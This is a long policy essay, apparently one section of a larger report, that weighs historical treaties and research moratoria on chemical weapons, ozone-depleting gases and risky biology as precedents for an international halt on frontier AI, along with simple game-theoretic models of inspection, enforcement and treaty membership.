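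Routine visits cover only declared sites, so the treaty also provides for challenge inspections. Any member can demand one anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council, a body of 41 states, can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within twelve hours. Under what the treaty calls managed access, the host may cover equipment or close off some rooms, but it must then try to address the suspicion in another way.

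No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. An accuser would have to risk exposing its intelligence sources, and if inspectors found nothing, the accused would look innocent. The United States also weakened the procedure in 1998, when Congress passed a law that lets the president refuse an inspection on grounds of national security. The treaty does not allow such a refusal.

The American chemical industry supported the treaty. Its main trade association helped negotiators design the inspection rules, held trial inspections at members' plants and lobbied the Senate to ratify. Companies did not want to be associated with poison gas, and managed access protected their trade secrets. The treaty also restricts trade in the listed chemicals with countries that have not joined, and the association estimated that staying out could cost American exporters up to $600 million a year. The Senate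 approved the treaty in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26.

Supporters of AI rules could copy the trade restriction, but they would find it much harder to win over the companies. Chemical firms did not sell chemical weapons, so they gave up almost no business by accepting the ban, whereas a halt would restrict AI companies' main product.

### Stockpiles destroyed, and poison used

Eight members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, most of it Russian or American. The last declared stockpile was eliminated in July 2023, when the United States finished burning or neutralising its share, eleven years after the treaty's extended deadline. The American programme cost roughly $40 billion, largely because of safety and environmental demands. The treaty was only partly responsible for the destruction, since Congress had already ordered most of the ageing American stock destroyed in 1985. But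 it also committed Russia to destroying its weapons and let foreign inspectors watch the work.

Syria joined the treaty under threat of force. After a nerve-gas attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus in August 2013, President Obama threatened air strikes, and the United States and Russia agreed that Syria would join and hand over its weapons. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes but kept some back, and investigators later blamed its forces for several more attacks. Russia used its Security Council veto in 2017 to end the joint UN and OPCW team that assigned blame, so in 2018 the OPCW's members voted to give the agency that power. The United States fired missiles at Syrian targets in 2017, and again with Britain and France in 2018. The OPCW's members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021. No Syrian government offered to help inspectors find the remaining weapons until after rebels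 overthrew President Assad in December 2024.

Russia's case is more troubling for anyone who wants a treaty to bind a great power. The OPCW confirmed in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Six months later somebody used a nerve agent on Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in Salisbury, England, and the same poison later killed a local woman. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and the OPCW's laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the poison. More than 20 countries expelled about 150 Russian diplomats, and Western governments imposed sanctions. In 2020 a nerve agent of the same family nearly killed Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council in 2023. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chemical weapons in Ukraine, which Russia denies, as it denies involvement in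 both poisonings.

### Why arms control is rare

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals usually don't agree to inspections, even when both would save money and be better off without an arms race, because inspection thorough enough to reassure one side may also show it how to attack the other. The same problem hampered the Baruch Plan.

In their model, one state might arm in secret and another state watches it. An attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ in any one period. The watching state detects the attempt with probability τ and then ends the deal. By avoiding an arms race or war, the deal saves an amount S, which is the most that the watcher can offer as a reward for obeying. Successful arming would leave the cheat better off by W than if it were caught and punished. Without the model's discount for future payoffs, the first state obeys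 if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λW − k.

The left side is the reward the inspected state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is its expected gain from arming minus the cost. If λ = 0.2, S = 10, W = 40 and k = 1, the right side is 7, and the inequality holds only if τ, the watcher's chance of catching an attempt, is at least 0.625. Suppose that any inspection good enough to push τ above 0.5 would also reveal so many weaknesses that the watcher would rather attack than keep the bargain. No level of inspection can satisfy both states, although a deal would benefit both.

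Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that ran his personal security. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

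A deal is still possible without inspectors if a state can see enough from outside. In the 1920s the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because the ships took years to build and were hard to hide from spies and newspapers. They failed to limit aircraft, because a factory for civilian planes could soon make bombers, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how weak its forces were. Satellites later allowed states to count missile silos. In the worked example, a satellite with a 65% chance of detection would be enough for a deal without inspectors.

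Rivals can also redesign inspections to reveal less. When the United States and the Soviet Union first discussed banning medium-range missiles, in the early 1980s, American negotiators demanded access anywhere at any time, then realised that they could not accept the same at home. The 1987 treaty gave inspectors much less access. At one missile factory the Americans used a sensor that could identify a banned missile as it left without revealing the design of permitted ones. Such a change raises the amount of inspection a state can safely accept. If the limit in the example rose from 50% to 70%, any detection rate between 62.5% and 70% would work. Coe and Vaynman add that a neutral inspectorate can help if both sides trust it, and that open societies are easier to monitor.

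The arms races they study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure does not measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused. They also treat domestic politics as mostly a by-product of the trade-off. Vaynman gives domestic politics a larger part in her own later book, where she argues, according to the New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, that a change of leader or social unrest can open the way to arms control. In their model, they also assume that a state punishes the cheating it detects, but nobody punished Moscow much after 1990.

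The theory helps explain why the two conventions turned out so differently. Most chemical plants belong to private firms and contain few military secrets, whereas the concern in the American review of the protocol was biodefence laboratories, which contain many. AI data centres fall in between. They are large and hard to hide, like battleships, but a company's most valuable secrets are stored on the same machines an inspector would want to examine.

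### A synthesis of 224 studies

Case histories can be chosen to suit almost any argument. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, tried to measure the record as a whole. According to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, the team went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that estimated a treaty's effects with numbers. About 82 of these gave enough detail to combine, and they covered 53 treaties, as a co-author explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

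Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average. Outside trade and finance, the only design feature associated with better results was an enforcement mechanism, meaning a specific penalty imposed by a court, committee or other authority. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, give financial sanctions and expulsion as examples. Oversight, transparency and complaint procedures made no detectable difference. Treaties negotiated among fewer countries also seemed to do better.

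This finding counts against the view that inspection alone would make an AI treaty work, but the method behind it has serious limits. To combine studies of subjects as different as child labour and trade, the analysis converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. A treaty that reduces some harm by 5 points scores 1 in a small study with a standard error of 5, and 2.5 in a larger study with a standard error of 2. Because the score depends on the certainty of a result as well as its size, a low average does not prove that treaties do nothing.

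Governments also don't adopt treaties or penalties at random. They may accept penalties mainly where they already intend to obey, which would make enforcement look more useful than it is. Human rights monitors have also become stricter over the years, so a country's record can appear to worsen after it signs a treaty even if its conduct stays the same. The synthesis left out treaties between only two countries, so it provides no evidence on the missile agreements between Washington and Moscow, and no direct evidence on a deal between the United States and China. Treaty drafters can reasonably treat its result on enforcement as a hint, but it is a weak basis for dismissing treaties in general.

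### When a great power cheats

The Soviet Union broke the biological ban with an industrial-scale weapons programme. Under the chemical ban, Russia destroyed some 40,000 tonnes of weapons in front of inspectors. If Western governments are right, it also kept or made enough chemical agent to poison individuals, and later used chemicals on the battlefield. Both cases support the objection that strong states evade binding rules, but the evasion was far smaller where inspectors had access. Inspection explains only part of that difference, because Russia had other reasons to scrap old weapons and the United States helped pay for destroying them.

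Inspection did not solve the problem of punishing violators. Laboratories confirmed the poison used in Salisbury within weeks, and the response was strong by diplomatic standards, but Navalny was attacked two years later. Syria, a much weaker state, kept using gas despite air strikes, while Russia protected it at the Security Council. If an AI treaty referred violations to the Council, the United States and China could veto their own punishment. Penalties that other members can apply without a Council vote, such as the chemical treaty's trade restrictions, would be harder to block, though China could retaliate against them.

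*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) names the chemical convention as one of its models for a system that could stop large training runs. The comparison is fair as long as dangerous AI needs large data centres. If the work could move to thousands of ordinary computer rooms, inspectors would face the problem that Mahley described in biology. The world can also tolerate less cheating on a halt to AI than on the chemical ban. A small hidden stock of nerve agent can kill people without threatening the countries that obey the ban, but a single hidden project that produced superintelligence could defeat the purpose of a halt.

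## The ozone treaty: expected and actual costs

The ozone treaty is a better test of the cost objection than the ban on poison gas, because it phased out a legal and profitable product. The chemical industry accepted the poison gas ban partly because it didn't sell any. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which are stable and non-toxic gases, to cool refrigerators and cars, blow foam, clean circuit boards and propel sprays. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut CFC production, and they later agreed to end it.

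### From a calculation to a treaty

In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, worked out that CFCs last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom destroys ozone without being used up, so one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. A thinner ozone layer lets through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

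This was a prediction, and nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs if good evidence showed that they were harmful, but said there was none. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but other uses kept growing. The American industry's lobby warned that equipment worth about $135 billion depended on CFCs. That figure was the value of the equipment rather than the cost of a ban, since owners could keep running most of it until it wore out.

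DuPont shelved its search for CFC substitutes around 1980, when the threat of further regulation faded. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year DuPont resumed its search and came out in favour of international limits on CFCs, and in 1988 it promised to stop making them. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, mention that DuPont held patents on several promising substitutes and may have hoped to gain market share.

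Governments adopted the protocol on 16 September 1987. The first version required rich countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and gave poorer countries ten more years. In 1990 the members agreed to a full phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the rich countries' deadline forward to 1996. Every country has now ratified the treaty. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, ozone should return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic and by 2040 over most of the world.

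### Why countries joined

The treaty bans trade between members and non-members in CFCs and in products that contain them. A country that stayed out could still make refrigerators with CFCs, but it could not sell them to members. Duncan Brack, who wrote a study of these rules, notes that the treaty exempts non-members that can show they are meeting its limits. The negotiators later disagreed about the ban's main purpose. Some thought it was to make countries join, and others thought it was to stop factories from moving to non-members.

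In 1990 the members added a fund through which rich countries pay developing countries' compliance costs. Its budget for 2024–26 was a record $965 million, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The ban and the fund worked together in India's case. India was planning to expand its CFC industry and at first refused to join. It signed in 1992, as its export market shrank and members promised payments, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

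The members also made the treaty easy to tighten. A scientific panel reports to them every three or four years. They can then vote to speed up the cuts for any chemical already on the list, and the vote binds every member without new ratification. Governments could therefore sign a weak text in 1987 while the science was still uncertain. Adding a new chemical requires a formal amendment, such as the one the members adopted in Kigali in 2016 to cut hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). HFCs replaced many CFCs and do not harm ozone, but they warm the climate.

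### A threat that nobody had to carry out

The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) that a treaty must require large changes, get countries to join, and get them to comply. Negotiators often achieve one of these by sacrificing another, for instance by weakening the limits until everyone is willing to sign. He thinks the Kyoto Protocol on climate change failed on all three. A country that exceeded its Kyoto limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But it could demand a generous limit for that period as a condition of staying in, so the penalty in effect depended on the offender's cooperation.

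Members of the ozone treaty can punish countries outside it by shutting out their goods, and they have a reason to do so. If members cut production while outsiders keep selling, the outsiders take the members' customers and the ozone layer benefits little. Because members gain by shutting those goods out, the threat was believable, and according to Barrett they never had to carry it out.

A simple model (the numbers are invented) shows how such a treaty can grow. Let c be a country's cost of joining, T the value of its foreign trade in the restricted goods, s the share of its export market inside the treaty, and F what the fund would pay it. Leaving aside the benefit of saved ozone, the country joins when

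sT + F > c, or s > (c − F) / T.

With c = 3, T = 5 and no fund, a country joins once members make up 60% of its market. If the fund pays 2, the threshold drops to 20%. Each new member raises that share for the countries still outside, so a few large members can bring in the rest.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in an excerpt reprinted by BlueDot Impact, argues that the United States would have gained from obeying the ozone treaty even if no other country had. American officials had compared the domestic costs and benefits of the cuts and wanted them for the domestic benefits. An AI treaty would have a similar country willing to go first only if a leading government came to think that restraint would benefit it even if its rivals carried on, and the race between the United States and China makes that much harder to believe.

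### What the forecasters got wrong

*Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?* (Hammitt, 2000) compared two forecasts of the American CFC phase-out with what happened. The government rationed CFCs with permits, so their price rose as supply shrank. The price of the last kilogram sold shows roughly what it cost users to do without one more kilogram.

The common claim that everyone exaggerated the cost of saving the ozone layer is only partly true. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, made the first forecast in May 1986. It was much too high for CFC-11 and CFC-12, the gases used in foam and cooling, and slightly too low for CFC-113, a solvent. The second forecast, published by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in August 1988, appears to have been too low.

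Both errors had to do with technology. By the early 1990s most new American cars had air conditioners that ran on a gas called HFC-134a. In 1986 nobody could produce it commercially, and the first forecast did not anticipate its use. By 1988 companies had spent two years looking hard for alternatives. But the treaty's members then brought the deadlines forward, so firms had to make some cuts before the cheaper substitutes were ready. Hammitt thinks this explains part of the EPA's error.

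These comparisons cover the cost of the last kilogram and give little indication of the total cost. Opponents of the phase-out offered a total from *The High Cost Of Cool*, a 1994 forecast by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. It put the cost of replacing or converting American cooling equipment at $44.5 to $99.4 billion over ten years, or $17 to $38 per person per year for about 260 million Americans. Lieberman argues in *Doomsday Déjà vu*, published by the same institute, that the costs were substantial and the danger much smaller than claimed. Barrett judges the costs modest and the harm avoided large, mainly because of deaths from skin cancer. A rich country could bear the cost even at the institute's highest figure.

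### Do regulators usually overestimate costs?

CFCs could be an unusual case. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared forecasts with later findings for 28 rules, mostly American rules on pollution and safety at work. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for only three. The table gives some examples from the earlier 1999 version, which covered 25 rules and counted a forecast as accurate if it fell within about 25% of the result.

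| Rule | Forecast cost | Actual cost | Main reason for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride in factories | $1 billion in total | $228–278 million | A new process reduced workers' exposure |
| Cotton dust in textile mills | $280 million a year | $83 million a year | Mills modernised to meet foreign competition |
| Formaldehyde in foundries | $11.4 million a year | $6 million a year | The agency overlooked an existing substitute |
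| Sulphur dioxide from power stations, first phase | $450–860 million a year | $726–832 million a year | Cheaper coal, but heavy early spending on equipment |
| Monitoring of waste water in Ontario | C$43.6 million | C$50.9 million | Errors for different industries partly cancelled out |

Campaigners for regulation quote results like the first three, but the total cost can mislead. Suppose an agency expects 100 factories to each spend $200,000 and remove 75 tonnes of pollution, for a total of $20 million and 7,500 tonnes. If half of the factories ignore the rule, the total cost is $10 million, and the agency seems to have overestimated it by a factor of two. But each tonne cost what the agency predicted, and the public got half the benefit. Something like this happened with an American rule on fumes from coke ovens. A consultant predicted that three steel firms would spend about $91 million,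 but they spent $5–7 million, largely because they did not fully comply.

When Harrington and colleagues looked at unit cost, the cost of each tonne removed or each worker protected, most of the bias disappeared. The EPA and the federal workplace safety agency underestimated it about as often as they overestimated it. Unit costs were consistently overestimated only for rules that worked through prices or tradable permits, as the CFC rules did. Such rules let companies find the cheapest method, which officials can hardly predict. These rules are also over-represented in the sample, because economists like to study them.

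All these forecasts came from regulators. There is less evidence on industry's own forecasts, but it points more clearly towards exaggeration. When California planned stricter exhaust limits for cars, its regulator expected them to add $114 to the cost of a car, while the industry expected $788. The regulator's later survey found that the actual figure was $83. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Government Regulation* (2015) finds "a clear pattern" of overestimates by companies and trade associations. It is an advocate's fact sheet, though, and its acid rain case is weaker than it looks. Industry had warned of up to $1,500 per ton of sulphur dioxide, and permits later sold for about $150, but Harrington and colleagues report that the fair comparison is a forecast of $250 against a price of about $125.

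Government reviewers have not settled the matter. The US budget office has claimed that regulators more often underestimate costs or overestimate benefits, and the economist Frank Ackerman examines that claim in his review of the literature. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, a later EPA working paper by Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, reviewed studies of 13 major EPA rules. Only a few of the studies offered evidence on total cost, and all of them had gaps in their data.

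A lawmaker should probably discount an AI company's forecast of its own compliance costs, but this evidence doesn't justify a fixed discount of half or nine-tenths. The evidence also has little bearing on the cost of a halt. Harrington and colleagues counted what companies spent to comply but not the innovations that rules prevented, and lost innovations would be most of the cost of a halt.

### The gas that should have disappeared

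The treaty required all countries to stop producing CFCs by 2010. In 2018 American scientists reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling more slowly than expected, which meant somebody was releasing more of it. Reporters and environmental investigators then found Chinese foam makers using the banned gas.

Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, located much of the source from measurements taken outside the country. Instruments on islands in South Korea and Japan recorded spikes of CFC-11 whenever the wind carried polluted air over them, and the spikes grew after 2012. The team used weather records to model where the air had come from, and estimated that eastern China released about 7,000 tonnes (±3,000) more a year in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, mainly in and around the provinces of Shandong and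 Hebei. This accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global increase. The team could not locate the source of the rest because large parts of the world have too few monitoring stations.

Park, Western and colleagues (2021) report in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* that China closed some illegal plants and that by 2019 its CFC-11 emissions had fallen below their old level. They believe the world avoided any substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery, and suggest that the scientists' reports and China's response may be the reason. But emissions of other gases that come from making CFC-11 had begun to fall a year or two before those of CFC-11 itself, so production may already have been falling when the first report came out. The region also still held up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 than before, probably in new foam, and this will leak out slowly.

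The enforcement objection is too strong if it means that nobody can catch violations inside a powerful and secretive country. Foreigners caught this violation with equipment on their own soil, which avoided Coe and Vaynman's problem that inspections can also show where to attack. But about five years passed between the start of the rise in emissions and the first public report. The delay did little harm because ozone recovers over decades, but AI changes faster, and by the middle of 2027 ChatGPT had been public for less than five years. A secret training run also releases no gas for a neighbour to measure, so outsiders would have to look for its buildings, chips and electricity use.

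Private manufacturers saving money on foam seem to have done the cheating, and the Chinese government had little reason to protect them. The government might behave very differently if foreigners exposed a military AI project of its own.

Monitoring is still incomplete. At the members' meeting in November 2026, delegates were dealing with another gap between what countries report and what instruments measure, this time for the gas HFC-23. The treaty also exempts CFCs and similar chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, because negotiators expected that use to shrink and very little to escape. According to a study described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), that use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and the leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery by about seven years. Exempting small AI models or research projects from a rule relies on a similar forecast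 about how people will use them.

### Is there a substitute for frontier AI?

People used CFCs to keep food cold and make cushions soft, and hardly anyone cared which gas was used. The companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to make the replacements, so the treaty opened a new market for them as it closed the old one. Barrett calls the starting conditions "unusually favourable". Frontier AI is different because customers are buying the capability itself. Under a halt, a company could keep selling its existing models and build specialised tools for medicine or engineering, which might be enough for many customers. But anyone who wants a system more capable than today's has no safer product to switch to.

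Supporters of binding rules can answer that substitutes seem close to ready only in hindsight. HFC-134a was not for sale in 1986 either, and DuPont stopped looking for alternatives when it no longer expected a ban. If developers had to show that a system would stay under control before they could build it, they would have a strong reason to pay for research on control. This is a good argument for making a halt conditional on proof of safety instead of permanent.

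Still, a rule cannot guarantee that the technology will arrive. When American regulators limited lead in workplace air in 1978, they counted on new smelting methods that were still being developed. About 16 years later, the methods were not in use, the one American smelter to try one of them had gone bankrupt, and lead in the plants' air still exceeded the limit. Companies had instead made their workers safer with better hygiene and protective gear, but nobody has comparable protection against superintelligence.

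With no substitute for frontier AI, giving it up might cost a country 20 instead of 3 in the model of joining. If its trade is still worth 5 and the fund still pays 2, members would have to make up 360% of its market before it joined, which is impossible. Members could bring the threshold back to 60% by threatening more trade, for example by cutting off advanced chips and other goods worth 30 in all. But Barrett warns that threats usually become less believable as they become more severe. Banning foreign refrigerators protected the members' own manufacturers, while a broad trade war with China or the United States would hurt everyone who took part.

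## Research moratoria in biology, and technologies left undeveloped

The ozone treaty phased out a product that people were already buying. In biology, scientists and governments have several times tried to stop a line of work before anyone had built a business on it. Superintelligence does not exist yet, so at first sight these cases look like better precedents for halting it than the ozone treaty.

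### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

In the early 1970s scientists in California learned to join DNA from one species to DNA from another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a common gut bacterium. Other scientists worried that the bacterium might escape and infect people, and he put the experiment off. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments that seemed most dangerous, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. The request had no legal force, but nobody has found a laboratory that ignored it.

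The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 scientists, with a few lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need sealed rooms and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and scientists would leave a few experiments undone. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, turned the agreement into detailed guidelines in 1976.

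The guidelines bound only scientists who took federal money, though companies mostly followed them too. They made some research harder. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to make human insulin in bacteria had to fly to a British military laboratory to find a secure enough room. The start-up Genentech avoided the strictest rules by building its DNA chemically instead of taking it from human cells, and it made human insulin first. Another insulin team, in San Francisco, admitted in 1977 that it had used a piece of bacterial DNA before the authorities approved it.

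As researchers gained experience without an accident, officials relaxed the guidelines from 1979, and by the early 1980s they had exempted most experiments. Congress debated several bills but passed none. American regulators approved insulin made by bacteria in 1982, so the episode delayed the technology by a few years at most.

Asilomar shows that ambitious scientists will stop for a while even when they are competing for discoveries. But the field was small, the pause was short, and everybody expected to go back to work. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was taking up the same techniques for the secret weapons programme that broke the Biological Weapons Convention. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) suggests that rules like those for genetic engineering might suit AI that is easy to obtain but could do great harm. It also finds that effective controls mostly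 depend on physical things that inspectors can monitor. Asilomar had little of that and relied on scientists agreeing about the danger, but AI developers do not agree about the danger of AI.

### Cloned babies and edited embryos

After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, many countries, including Britain, France and Japan, banned cloning people. Hardly any government wanted to allow cloned babies, but they failed to agree on a treaty. One group, which included the United States, insisted that a treaty also forbid cloning embryos for research, and in 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead. The US Congress split over the same question and never passed a federal ban. Even so, nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned child.

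Heritable genome editing is a harder test because more people want it. It means changing an embryo's genes in a way that the child will pass on to its descendants. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, announced that he had created the first edited babies, twin girls. As NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) recounts, nobody knew then whether the method was safe for the girls or for later generations. China's rules already forbade what he did but attached no clear criminal penalty, so a Chinese court convicted him of practising medicine illegally and sent him to prison for three years. Legislators made the act itself a crime in 2021.

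The authorities punished He Jiankui, but they learned of his experiment only after the twins were born, when a journalist found the trial documents and He published his own videos. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans and had not reported him. He wanted credit for the work, and someone who wanted only the result would have been much harder to catch.

In May 2025 three organisations that represent gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable gene editing. Their members treat patients with genetic changes that children do not inherit, so a moratorium would do them little harm, whereas another scandal would do them a good deal. The chemical industry had similar reasons to support the ban on poison gas.

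Other companies want to go ahead. Three start-ups, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, were considering pregnancies with gene-edited embryos in 2025, according to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*. Manhattan closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics. Bibaleze.si's *Otroci po naročilu*, a Slovenian article that draws on British and American reports, says Preventive has raised $30 million from backers who include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and has considered working in the United Arab Emirates, where the rules are looser. Preventive's founder says he has no current plans for pregnancies and will publish his safety results first, whatever they are.

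The US Congress bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials with edited embryos. Companies may still do laboratory research, and Tie told NPR that she hopes to collect enough data to persuade Congress to lift the ban. She argues that if editing proves safe, withholding it from families with hereditary diseases would be unethical. One couple who carry a hereditary cancer risk have invested in her company and given it embryos. Most scientists think it is too early to start pregnancies with edited embryos, and some doubt that these will ever be safe. Alta Charo, a specialist in law and bioethics, fears "genome-editing tourism" to countries with weaker rules.

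So far the bans have mostly held, with one proven violator in eight years. But the technique has become more accurate and has attracted investors. Because the American rule forbids the last step but allows the research leading up to it, the temptation to take that step grows every year.

### Mirror bacteria

The most recent of these proposed bans is on creating mirror bacteria, which nobody is yet able to do. Many molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things use almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made from the opposite forms. Immune systems, predators and most medicines work by recognising the shapes of molecules, so they might fail to stop it.

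In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating a mirror organism, and published a 299-page technical report with the warning. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that several of them had once seen creating one as a long-term goal, and that they thought it was at least a decade away. The danger is uncertain because there is no mirror organism to study. British government advisers have said that a mirror bacterium's reversed structure might also make it less able to infect normal cells, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language summary of the debate. The same article reports that the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers also issued a warning in 2026.

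The United States has gone furthest towards a rule. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, forbids federal funding for several kinds of dangerous work on germs, including the creation of mirror organisms. Applicants must state in writing whether their research falls under the ban, and each year a review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that say it does not. Scientists who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

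The formula for when obeying is the better choice, p > G / (G + L), gives a rough idea of how strong this deterrent is. If an audit always exposed a false denial, p would be at most 0.25, and at that value obeying would be the better choice once the loss was more than three times the gain. Five years without grants would meet that condition for most university biologists. A privately funded laboratory has much less to lose, and according to the policy itself, stopping all such work would take a new law.

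No government had banned mirror-life research by statute as of September, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute over the new American policy on high-risk pathogen research. Scientists disagree about whether a ban now would be wise, and many complain that the policy as a whole is vague. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks it could be too loose or too strict. Forty projects that officials suspended in 2025 remain on hold, and about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The cost objection has some force here, because a ban aimed at a few catastrophic experiments has also stopped some ordinary medical research.

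RAND's *Mirror Life* (2026) calls for a strategy to stop anyone, anywhere, from creating the first mirror organism. The usual approach of monitoring a technology and managing its harms would come too late, because the knowledge to reproduce a mirror organism could spread quickly once one existed. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, RAND also concludes that prevention has to include China and that an agreement among allies alone could provoke a race.

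The argument against creating mirror bacteria closely resembles the argument for halting superintelligence, because a single success at either, anywhere, might be irreversible. But the economics are very different. A ban on mirror bacteria would cost companies little, since they could keep making mirror-image molecules for drugs without building a living cell. If mirror bacteria never appear, that will be weak evidence that governments can stop a profitable technology.

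### Catalogues of restraint

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas, a scholar of law and AI, describes dozens of cases of restraint from across the history of technology. They include nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons, an early Soviet internet and a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. He also includes most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered. His full list had about 160 candidates, many of which still needed proper study.

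Maas does not say how many of the 160 cases involved a strong incentive to go ahead. He grants that some governments gave up because a technology looked unworkable or too expensive, and others because of infighting between officials. He sees real concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure in only "a few cases". Some entries are also doubtful. For example, he attributes the decline of the early electric car partly to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but the batteries of the time were also poor.

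AI Impacts, a research group, used a narrower definition in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for cases in which somebody could have expected large gains from a technology but held back because of harm to other people. Its researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then picked promising ones to investigate. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases they had investigated and eleven they had not, including human genetic engineering.

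| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling the planet by geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Opposition from scientists and activists to early experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local protest that became national, and accidents |
| Infecting volunteers to test Covid-19 vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives | Ethics boards, which take the blame for harm but get little credit for benefits |

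These sums are large, but most of the gains would have gone to the rest of the world. A vaccine company that delivered a month earlier could not have collected the full value of the lives it saved. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. The taboo on geoengineering research also proved fragile. After a prominent scientist broke it in 2006, the number of papers grew more than twentyfold within about two years.

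### Did regulation stop American nuclear power?

In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission forecast that reactors would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. Their share has been about 20% since the late 1980s. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress set up in the mid-1970s, kept adding requirements until new plants were no longer profitable. The group's researchers say that safety rules made American plants ten times as expensive to build. If they are right, ordinary regulators stopped a valuable technology for decades without a police state, while the rest of the economy kept growing.

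The rival explanation is that nuclear power was a bad investment anyway. Demand for electricity grew much more slowly after the oil crisis of 1973, and high interest rates raised the cost of plants that took a decade to build. Power companies cancelled dozens of reactor orders before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Two new reactors that opened in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 cost more than twice the original estimate.

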